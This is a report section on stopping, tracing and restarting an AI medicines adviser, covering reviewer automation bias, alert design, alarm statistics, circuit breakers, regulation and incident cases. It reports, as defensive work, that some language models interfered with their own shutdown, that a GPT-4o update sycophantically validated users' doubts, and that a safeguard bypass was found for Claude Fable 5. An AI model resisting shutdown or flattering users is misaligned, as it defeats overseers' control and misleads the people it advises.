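These groups are small, and the physicians themselves decided what counted as support. The wrong answers that looked well supported may have been the more plausible ones. The citations should still be kept, because CORA was right 92.9% of the time when most raters found a supporting citation, compared with 65.8% otherwise. A pharmacist's screen should show the leaflet passage itself next to the claim, with the relevant number and any condition about the patient highlighted.

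In pathology, the harm was rarer. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) asked medical experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in images, with 25% as the decisive threshold. In 67 of 560 assessments with AI support, the expert switched to the AI's side of the threshold. Of these switches, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 introduced one, so experts abandoned a correct judgement for wrong advice in about 7% of the assessments. Time pressure did not change that rate but appeared to make the resulting errors larger, which is a reason not to shorten a queue by telling reviewers to hurry.

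In a randomised trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), adopting a wrong AI output caused harm in only 12 of 5,264 observations (0.2%). But the model displayed a wrong prediction only 120 times, so such harm occurred in a tenth of the cases where it was possible. The adviser's reviewers have a harder job, because 90 of the 585 drafts they review are unsafe.

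How easily a person can check the advice also matters. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that people defer to the algorithm more as verification gets harder. A pharmacist can compare "two hours" with a leaflet in seconds, but may need several minutes to check a claim about three interacting drugs.

### Hiding the draft until the reviewer has judged

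One possible remedy is to show the pharmacist the question and the sources first. She writes down the essential part of her answer, such as "restart tonight, no extra tablets", before she sees the draft. She then has to resolve any difference between the two.

The evidence for this order is limited. Chanda and colleagues' physicians all answered before they saw CORA's answer, and still gave up a right answer in 35% of the cases where CORA was wrong. No group saw CORA's answer first, so the order may have helped, but it didn't solve the problem. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues that tested AI as a first or second opinion. Doctors did better with either order than with conventional resources, but this result concerns overall performance and doesn't show which order leads doctors to accept fewer wrong suggestions.

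Explanations have been less effective. *AI Consilium* also cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

Judging first also takes time. If it lengthens handling time from 6 minutes to 7, the mean wait with six reviewers rises from 3 minutes to 19, and the operator needs a seventh reviewer to bring the wait back below 3 minutes. It makes sense to reserve this procedure for answers in which one wrong number could injure someone.

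Operators can test the remedy on their own staff by adding drafts with known errors, that belong to no real patient, to the queue and counting how many of the errors reviewers catch under each procedure. This shows whether x is nearer 5% or 35%, and it gives reviewers regular practice at finding errors.

### Graded alerts in Nairobi clinics

The largest body of evidence on alerts from a language model comes from Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi. In its system, AI Consult, the clinician makes the decisions and the model checks them, so the person always commits first. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe three grades of response:

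- Green means no concern, and appears as a tick.
- Yellow means a moderate concern, and appears as a bell that the clinician can ignore.
- Red means a safety-critical problem. A window opens, and the clinician has to acknowledge it before continuing, but may then leave the decision unchanged.

Much of the work went into preventing alarm fatigue. In early tests, red alerts appeared too often for gaps in the patient's history. Acting on all of them would have required too big a change in how Penda's clinicians recorded histories, so the team relaxed the threshold for those alerts. Acknowledging one alert could also trigger a check on an unfinished section and produce another alert. Alerts came too late when the model ran only as the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, because the clinician had often already explained the plan and was reluctant to take it back.

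The study covered nearly 40,000 visits at 15 clinics, with about half of the 106 clinicians using AI Consult. Independent physicians rated a sample of the records without knowing which group each came from. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI Consult group. OpenAI, whose GPT-4o model the tool used, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

Alerts alone changed little at first. Whether or not clinicians could see them, 35% to 40% of visits ended with a red alert unresolved. Penda then made the tool faster, appointed colleagues to coach the clinicians, and told each clinician how they compared with others. The rate fell to 20% among users and stayed at 40% in the comparison group, whose clinicians never saw the alerts.

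That measure should be interpreted with care, because clinicians can score well on it by following the model, which improves treatment only when the model is right. The colours were informative, since physicians found treatment errors in 68% of visits that ended in red, 54% in yellow and 34% in green. But with errors in a third of green visits, a green tick does not show that the treatment is safe.

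A later randomised trial in the same network, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), assigned 103 clinicians to work with or without AI Consult and analysed outcomes for 9,347 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of those whose clinicians did not. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, with an uncertainty range of 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial therefore rules out a large effect but leaves a small benefit possible. Clinicians with the tool also wrote better records and treatment plans.

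Experts also reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial. They rated 91.8% of the model's outputs as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4.2% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts considered the clinician's choice justified in only 28.4%. The main problem here was that clinicians neglected good advice, the reverse of automation bias. This may be partly because the trial added no incentives to follow the alerts.

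The adviser could grade its alarms. An answer that breaks a dosing rule would always go to a pharmacist before release. If the classifier score on a storage question is only mildly raised, the user would get the leaflet passage and the case would go to a weekly review. Pharmacists would then see fewer alarms, and a larger share of them would be correct.

### When the system fails to refer a crisis

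Having enough staff to review cases doesn't help patients whose cases never reach them. In a test by Ramaswamy and colleagues, ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency in 52% of responses to two evolving emergencies. It also told patients to see a doctor in 65% of responses to cases that they could safely monitor at home. A service that used such judgements to fill its pharmacists' queue would send them many mild cases and miss some of the urgent ones.

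In borderline cases, its recommendation also shifted more often when the message mentioned a friend or relative who played down the symptoms (13.3% of responses, compared with 3.3% normally).

ChatGPT Health's crisis banner directs users to 988, the American suicide and crisis line. An OpenAI spokesperson said that the service, like ChatGPT, should refer users there when they express suicidal intent (Advisory Board, 2026). Ramaswamy and colleagues tested seven scenarios involving suicidal thoughts, with and without test results and other medical findings, and collected 16 responses to each version. Their supplementary data include the number of times the banner appeared.

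| Scenario | With medical findings | Without medical findings |
|---|---|---|
| Thoughts of taking pills | 0 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
| Antidepressants have not worked | 16 of 16 | 7 of 16 |
| Worsening depression | 2 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| New parent short of sleep | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| First suicidal thoughts, under acute stress | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Suicidal thoughts after losing a job | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
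| Suicidal thoughts while drinking | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 |

The banner appeared in 41 of 224 responses (18%). Ramaswamy and colleagues also report that it appeared less reliably for patients who had thought of a method, even though they are at higher risk. Because there were only seven scenarios, the evidence that the banner appears inconsistently is much stronger than the evidence that it appears less reliably for higher-risk patients.

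The test was also limited because the prompt made the service choose one of four levels of urgency, even if it would normally have asked a question first, and because clinicians wrote all the cases. Newer general chatbots have done better on different questions. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, which covers respiratory problems, chatbots underestimated the urgency of between 8% (ChatGPT-5.5) and 22% (Grok 4.1) of high-risk cases. Even 8% is too high for an adviser to rely on the model alone to recognise an emergency.

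A separate check should therefore decide whether to show a crisis message, and it should run on the patient's words before the primary model drafts anything. The operator can set the check to err toward showing the message, because an unnecessary phone number does little harm. The patient still has to make the call, so if the service has staff on duty, the check should alert one of them at the same time, and that person should have a written procedure for contacting the patient.

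### Choosing cases by who is more likely to be right

The monitor sends a case to a pharmacist when the draft looks risky. But a question that is hard for the model may be just as hard for the pharmacist. Learning to defer, a method that Madras, Pitassi and Zemel named in *Predict Responsibly* (2018), trains the system to consider both error rates and hand over the cases in which a person is likely to do better.

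Let p_m be the probability that the model's draft is wrong and p_h the probability that the person's answer would be wrong. If L_w is the harm from a wrong answer and k the cost of the wait and the reviewer's time, handing over is better than releasing the draft when

L_w × (p_m − p_h) > k.

Suppose a wrong answer does 100 units of harm, a prepared message sending the patient to her own doctor does 8, and k is 2.

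| Question | Release the draft | Ask the pharmacist | Use the prepared text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common pair of medicines (model wrong 5%, pharmacist 1%) | 5 | 1 + 2 = 3 | 8 |
| Rare combination (model wrong 20%, pharmacist 25%) | 20 | 25 + 2 = 27 | 8 |

The pharmacist should get the question about the common pair, and the patient with the rare combination should get the prepared text. A monitor with a 10% threshold would instead release the draft about the common pair and send the pharmacist the question about the rare combination, which she is more likely to get wrong.

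A person won't necessarily improve on the model. *AI Consilium* cites a randomised trial by Goh and colleagues in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 alone performed strongly. Operators therefore have to measure p_h.

Comparing the model's error rate with the pharmacist's takes more data than calibrating a monitor. For a sample of questions, the operator needs the model's answer, the pharmacist's independent answer and a third person's verdict on both. Estimating an error rate of about 2% to within one percentage point takes roughly 750 questions of each type. The sample must include questions that the system would normally answer itself, because pharmacists' results on flagged cases don't show how they would do on the rest.

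Error rates also have to be measured under conditions that match real work. A pharmacist may have an error rate of 1% when she answers alone in a quiet room, and a much higher one at the end of a shift with a fluent but wrong draft in front of her. A new model version changes p_m, and new staff change p_h, so both need to be measured regularly.

The value of k depends on the queue. If a longer wait raises k to 5, asking the pharmacist about the common pair carries a loss of 6, compared with 5 for releasing the draft. A rule trained on the assumption that someone is always free would still send her the case, so the software has to update k with the current waiting time.

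## Stopping the whole service and restarting it

On an ordinary day the illustrative adviser's monitor raises about 49 alarms an hour, and the system responds to each by repairing, replacing or escalating one draft. None of these alarms is by itself a reason to stop the service. But if an update has made the primary model worse at dosing intervals, every patient who asks about a dose is at risk, including those whose drafts pass the monitor. The operator has to look at the alarms as a group to notice this.

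### When alarms add up

The simplest rule is to stop the service when the number of alarms in an hour exceeds a set limit. Even in a healthy service, the count varies by chance, and most hours have between 42 and 56 alarms. A limit of 80 would almost never cause a false stop, but if the true rate rose to 73 an hour, the hourly count would take about five hours on average to exceed the limit.

A cumulative-sum test, which the British statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, is faster because it adds up small excesses. The operator chooses a reference value halfway between the normal rate and the rate it wants to detect. For the adviser these are 49 and 73, so the reference is 61. The software keeps a running total:

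new total = max(0, old total + alarms this hour − 61).

When the total reaches 30, the test signals that action is needed. A normal hour changes the total by 49 − 61 = −12, so it stays near zero. At 73 alarms an hour, the total grows by 12 an hour and reaches 30 after about two and a half hours, by which time the service has answered some 2,100 questions. This assumes the software updates the total continuously. If it updates only on the hour, the test takes three hours to signal. With continuous updates, a more serious fault that causes 300 alarms an hour would trigger the test in under eight minutes.

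If alarms arrived independently at a steady 49 an hour, chance alone would trigger this test less than once in ten years. Halving the limit to 15 would halve the delay but cause a false trigger about every 11 days. Real alarms aren't steady, because more patients write on some days than on others. The operator should therefore compare the count with the normal figure for that time of the week, or count alarms per thousand questions.

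A fall in alarms can be just as serious. The monitor may have crashed, or a new version of the primary model may make errors that the monitor doesn't recognise. A second total, which grows when alarms fall below a reference of 37, would reach 30 about 49 minutes after the alarms stopped completely.

Neither total shows what has changed. The 24 extra alarms an hour could all be false, for instance because a new group of users has arrived. They could also come from about 28 extra unsafe drafts an hour, of which the monitor catches 90%. About seven more unsafe answers than usual would then reach patients in the two and a half hours. If the monitor catches only half of the new errors, the same number of alarms would mean about 67 more unsafe answers than usual.

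Pharmacists can read 20 recently flagged drafts to find out whether the advice has become worse. About two of the 20 will be unsafe if the extra alarms are false, and about nine if they are real. Five pharmacists can read four drafts each in 24 minutes.

### Circuit breakers

Software engineers already have an automatic switch for failing components, the circuit breaker, which Michael Nygard popularised in a 2007 book. It has three states, with names from electrical circuits:

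- **Closed.** Requests go to the component as usual, and the breaker counts failures.
- **Open.** After a set number of failures, such as five in a row, the breaker stops sending requests to the component and uses the fallback.
- **Half-open.** After a wait, perhaps a minute, the breaker lets a few trial requests through. It closes if they succeed and opens again if they fail.

An ordinary circuit breaker counts timeouts, lost connections and error codes. A response that recommends a wrong dose still arrives on time with the normal success code, so the breaker records a success and can stay closed all day while patients receive bad advice. The operator can add a second breaker that opens when the cumulative total reaches its limit. The ordinary breaker should stay in place because it reacts to an outage within seconds.

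The half-open state is a poor test of advice. In the example with 28 extra unsafe drafts an hour, about 4.4% of all drafts are unsafe, so ten trial drafts would all be safe 64% of the time. The breaker would probably close while the fault remained. The trial would also expose real patients to the fault. For the second breaker, it is safer to have the model write trial drafts in the background while patients get the prepared text, and to have a person decide when to close the breaker. Neural Simplex likewise requires more than the absence of an alarm before it returns control.

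### How much to stop

An operator rarely has to choose between carrying on and shutting down completely. From the narrowest to the widest, it can:

1. stop generated answers on one topic, such as missed doses, and show leaflet passages instead
2. switch off one feature, such as reading photographs of medicine boxes
3. roll the whole service back to an earlier version of the model, prompt or configuration
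4. withdraw all generated answers.

Suppose the fault in the example affects only dosing questions, which are a tenth of the total. The table shows the harm per hour when the penalty is 100 for a wrong answer and 2 for no answer, as in the cold-remedy question.

| Response | If the monitor catches 90% of the new errors | If it catches 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on | about 510 | about 2,900 |
| Stop the dosing topic | about 330 | about 330 |
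| Withdraw all generated answers | about 1,670 | about 1,670 |

Stopping only the affected topic is best in both columns, but staff can do this only if they know which topic it is. If they don't, the choice between carrying on and withdrawing all the answers depends on how many errors the monitor is missing, which is the hardest figure to find out during an incident. An operator who cannot rule out the case in the second column should withdraw all the answers first, then restore each topic as pharmacists clear it.

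In *AGENTSAFE*, Khan, Joyce and Habiba (2025) propose a similar gradation for AI agents that use software tools. They want layers of containment proportionate to the risk, with formal guarantees about how reliably operators can interrupt an agent. Their framework is a design that leaves each operator to decide which layer suits which fault.

Whatever its scope, the stop has to work without the primary model's cooperation. In some tests, language models have interfered with the mechanism meant to shut them down. Even when a model doesn't interfere, adding a line to the prompt that forbids dosing advice only makes that advice less likely. The switch should therefore be in the ordinary code that routes each question, and staff should also be able to cut the connection to the model entirely.

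### Four services that stopped

An automated trading system at Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, caused heavy losses while engineers were still looking for the cause. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC) *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), a technician failed to copy new code to one of eight servers that sent orders to stock exchanges. That server still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the signal that activated it. When the market opened on August 1, 2012, the server kept buying and selling after it had completed the customers' orders. In about 45 minutes, 212 small orders led to more than four million trades, and Knight lost over $460 million. Knight settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

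In the hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that named the error. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. Knight's main risk monitor also depended on a person watching it, and its screen did not show the limits. As losses mounted, engineers tried to repair the live system. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, and the old fault then appeared there too. The SEC concluded that Knight's engineers needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market.

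A rollback is therefore safe only if everything around the old version is compatible with it. At Knight, incoming orders still carried the signal whose meaning had changed. If the adviser's engineers restore last month's model but keep this month's prompt and alarm threshold, they create an untested combination.

Tessa, a chatbot meant to help prevent eating disorders, could at first only choose from prewritten responses. Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) reports that Cass, the company that ran Tessa, added a feature that generated new answers. The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), which offered Tessa to the public, said nobody had told it about the change, while Cass said the contract covered the change. In May 2023 Sharon Maxwell, who had recovered from an eating disorder, asked Tessa for help, and it advised her to cut 500 to 1,000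 calories a day. NEDA took the chatbot down less than 24 hours after Maxwell sent the organization screenshots.

NEDA had passed an earlier complaint to Cass in October 2022, when Tessa told an expert to replace "unhealthy" snacks. Cass removed that passage but kept the service running. Cass said the passage came from the prewritten text, but the researchers who had built Tessa denied this. If the researchers were right, switching off the generative feature might have been enough. While the two sides disagreed about the source of the bad advice, NEDA had no good basis for stopping only part of the service.

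OpenAI took longer to withdraw an update to GPT-4o, but users still had a working service. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update made the model too eager to please, so that it validated users' doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. The company began releasing it on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. By Sunday, the company had seen from user feedback and internal signals that something was wrong. Engineers changed the model's standing instructions late that night as a quick partial fix, then began a full rollback on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable. The Decoder (2025) reported that free users got the previous version back before paying users did.

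The fourth stop followed a government order over security, not a problem with the quality of advice. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Three days later, the US government ordered it to cut off foreign nationals' access after learning of a way to bypass the model's safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Because the company couldn't check users' nationality in real time, it disabled the model for everyone. Anthropic disputed the order and argued that the method revealed only minor, already known flaws. Its other models stayed available, and Fable 5 returned on July 1.

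A business that had built an adviser on Fable 5 would have lost its primary model that evening, however well its own monitors worked. The law firm Greenberg Traurig told companies to examine how far AI models were built into their operations and what they needed to do to keep running. In practice, this means having a tested replacement with enough capacity to handle every question. An older model from the same supplier would have been enough this time, but not if the order had covered all of the supplier's models.

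| Service | What triggered the stop | How long it took | What users had afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital | Staff saw unwanted trades piling up | About 45 minutes from the first faulty order | No substitute, and Knight still held the unwanted shares |
| Tessa | One user's screenshots | Under 24 hours from the screenshots, seven months from an earlier complaint | A screening tool and a map of resources |
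| GPT-4o update | User feedback and internal signals | About three days to the first remedy, five to full rollback | The previous version |
| Claude Fable 5 | A government order | The same day | Older Claude models |

No automatic alarm stopped any of these services. Knight had earlier warnings in e-mails, NEDA had received a complaint, and OpenAI had expert testers who thought the model "felt" slightly off. None of them had a rule linking such a warning to a decision about stopping. The operator of an advice system can write such a rule. For example, one confirmed report of a dangerous dose could stop generated answers about that medicine until a pharmacist has investigated.

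### Tracing people who received bad advice

Stopping the service doesn't correct the answers it has already given. In the two and a half hours before the cumulative-sum test triggers, the adviser releases about 1,900 answers. If the monitor catches 90% of the new errors, about nine of these are unsafe. Six pharmacists would need almost 32 hours to read all 1,900 at six minutes per answer, and a patient could take several wrong doses in that time.

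A search is quicker. Engineers first estimate when the fault began, using the last time the cumulative total was zero as a reasonable guide. They then search the answers released since then for ones that resemble the confirmed errors. If the fault concerns the gap between doses and 150 answers mention one, six pharmacists can read those in two and a half hours, starting with the medicines that do harm soonest. They can read the remaining answers over the next few days.

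Each affected patient needs to know which statement was wrong and what to do now: "This morning we told you to leave two hours between doses. The correct gap is four hours. If you have already taken more than eight tablets today, call the poison centre now." If the error is dangerous, a pharmacist should phone the patient, who may not open a message until the evening.

Warning all 1,900 patients that their answer may have been wrong would be even faster, but only about one in 210 received an unsafe answer, and some patients might stop taking a medicine they need. A general warning makes sense when patients could be harmed before the search is finished. Even then, it should go only to people who asked about the affected medicine, and it should tell them what to check.

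All this requires records that link each answer to a patient, a model version and a prompt. Keeping them puts privacy at risk, especially when they contain health information. Anthropic keeps customer data from Fable 5 for 30 days to investigate misuse, and acknowledges that this policy has real drawbacks with customers. An advice service that deletes its conversations immediately protects privacy better, but after a fault it can only publish a notice, which the affected patients may not see.

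### People who depend on the service

Stopping a service also affects people who received no bad advice. When NEDA withdrew Tessa, it was already closing a helpline that had operated for more than 20 years. Morris (2023) reported in *Fortune* that the helpline's volunteers had handled calls from nearly 70,000 people in the previous year. NEDA later said it had never meant to suggest that Tessa could offer the same human connection, but because the closures overlapped, people who lost the chatbot could not simply return to the helpline. An operator should keep the service that an adviser replaces, or pay another organisation to serve its users, until it has shown that it can stop and restart the adviser while users still have somewhere to get help.

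Users can come to depend on a service without the operator noticing. OpenAI wrote that one of its biggest lessons from the GPT-4o update was how many people had started using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen less of a year earlier. A patient who has been reducing a medicine for weeks on the adviser's instructions may need the next step tomorrow. The operator can flag such patients as it identifies them, so that a pharmacist can phone them first after the service stops.

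Staff cannot answer everyone else, so most patients will have to rely on prepared text and another service that is open. The operator should state in the notice when it will next give an update, even if it can't yet say when the adviser will return.

### Deciding when to restart

Engineers normally restart a machine after they have found and repaired the fault, but with a generative model they may never find a single cause. OpenAI concluded that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may together have caused its update's behaviour. An operator can still restart the service based on measured evidence, as long as it decides beforehand how much evidence is enough.

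For the adviser, pharmacists could read 300 background drafts and allow a restart if at most six are unsafe. The service has a 97% chance of passing if the share of unsafe drafts is back to its normal 1%, but only a 2% chance if the share is still 4.4%. Reading the 300 drafts would take one pharmacist about 30 hours, or six pharmacists about five. This sample would miss a fault confined to rare questions, so the pharmacists should also test the topic that failed and ask the model the original questions again.

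Passing the same tests that the faulty version passed is not enough to justify restarting a service. OpenAI's GPT-4o update had looked good in automated evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, but the company had no launch test for excessive agreement. It has since promised to add one and to treat such behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even if other measurements look good.

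A supplier's model may also behave differently when it returns. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company trained a new safety classifier during the suspension. The classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also flags more harmless requests during routine coding. A business that switched back on July 1 would therefore have seen different refusals and fallbacks under the same model name. It should have remeasured its own false alarm rate before sending users back to the model.

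Anthropic restored access in stages. Some US organisations regained Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, after the government approved this on June 26. Fable 5 returned to the company's own services on July 1 and was to return to other companies' cloud platforms later. Many subscribers could temporarily use only part of their weekly allowance on it.

An advice service can bring its primary model back gradually so that staff can check every answer the model drafts. If 5% of questions go to the model, it writes about 42 drafts an hour, and six pharmacists can read them all before release. The other patients continue to get prepared text.

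Later stages have to last longer than engineers might expect. At 10% of traffic, the normal rate is 4.9 alarms an hour and the worrying rate is 7.3. With the same limit of 30, the cumulative-sum test still needs about 2,100 questions to detect the change, which now takes 25 hours, or just over two days of service. A quiet afternoon is therefore very little evidence that it is safe to move to full traffic. Knight also introduced its new code in stages over several days, but the fault did not appear until the orders that activated it arrived on August 1.

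### Practising the stop

Staff can run a drill at a quiet hour, triggering the stop and timing how long it takes for the last generated answer to go out. They should include answers already on their way to a screen, stored answers and background tasks, any of which may bypass the switch. Khan and colleagues suggest similar measures for tests before launch, including how long detection takes and whether containment works.

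Staff need to practice deciding to stop the service as well as using the switch. Occasionally, a manager can send the person on duty an invented alarm total and 20 prepared drafts, without warning, and see whether that person knows what they are allowed to stop. If the only person with the authority can't be reached, the manager will find out before a real fault occurs.

Drills can themselves cause faults. In October 2011 Knight used test data in a weekend disaster-recovery drill. One trading desk was still using the data when the market opened on Monday, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight added a check of test data to its recovery checklist but, according to the SEC, did not consider whether its controls could prevent erroneous orders from other causes. An adviser's staff should label every invented patient and question, and search the live records for those labels before ending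 the drill.

### What the rules require

The most direct legal duty to provide a stop is in Article 14(4)(e) of the European Union's AI Act. The people who oversee a high-risk AI system must be able to intervene in its operation or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. Article 15(4) requires such systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and lists backup and fail-safe plans as one way to achieve this. Recital 75, which explains the law's purpose but creates no separate duty, gives the example of mechanisms that safely interrupt a system when it meets "certain anomalies" or operates outside predetermined boundaries.

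These duties do not apply yet. An amending law took effect on July 27, 2026 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). It postponed the duties to December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I (CADE Project, *AI Omnibus enters into force across the European Union*). FEDIL, a Luxembourg industry federation, lists credit scoring in the first group and medical devices in the second. Many advice systems may fall into neither group. A medicines adviser that counts as a medical device could be high-risk, but a chatbot that only explains how to store tablets probably isn't.

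The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) covers deactivation more broadly in its AI Risk Management Framework, but the framework is voluntary. One item, which Mondaq reproduces, calls for mechanisms and clearly assigned responsibilities to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" AI systems whose performance or outcomes are inconsistent with their intended use. Another calls for procedures to respond to and recover from previously unknown risks. NIST describes the suggestions in its accompanying playbook as neither a checklist nor a set of steps to follow in full. It is revising the framework.

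Of the three regulators, only the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) addresses automated advice specifically. ASIC's *Regulatory Guide 255* (2016) expects licensed firms to have controls to suspend advice if they detect an error in an algorithm that is likely to cause clients a loss or break the law. Firms should also be able to control and monitor changes to the algorithm, keep records of changes going back seven years, and have plans for backup and disaster recovery. A firm that hires another company to build or run the algorithm remains responsible for the advice. Under a similar rule, NEDA could not have relied on Cass alone to know what Tessa could write.

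ASIC wrote the guide for systems based on decision rules, where staff can find and correct an error. A generative model that answers 1% of questions wrongly may have no single error that staff can find and correct, although some of its answers will probably cause losses every day. The firm would have to suspend such a service permanently under a strict reading of the guide, but might never have to suspend it under a loose one.

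The European and American texts give neither a rate of wrong answers that justifies a stop nor a deadline for the stop to take effect. The AI Act requires a safe state but doesn't define one for advice, where giving no answer can also do harm. None of the three sets of rules specifies in these provisions what users should get during a stop, how to trace people who have already acted on a wrong answer, or what evidence is enough for a restart.

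The operator has to write rules to fill these gaps before anything goes wrong. For the illustrative adviser, the rule might be that when the cumulative total reaches 30, the pharmacist on duty has 30 minutes to arrange a review of 20 flagged drafts. If five or more are unsafe, generated answers stop on the affected topics, or on all topics if the reviewers can't tell which are affected. If nobody completes the review in time, the software automatically stops all generated answers, and only the chief pharmacist can restart them.
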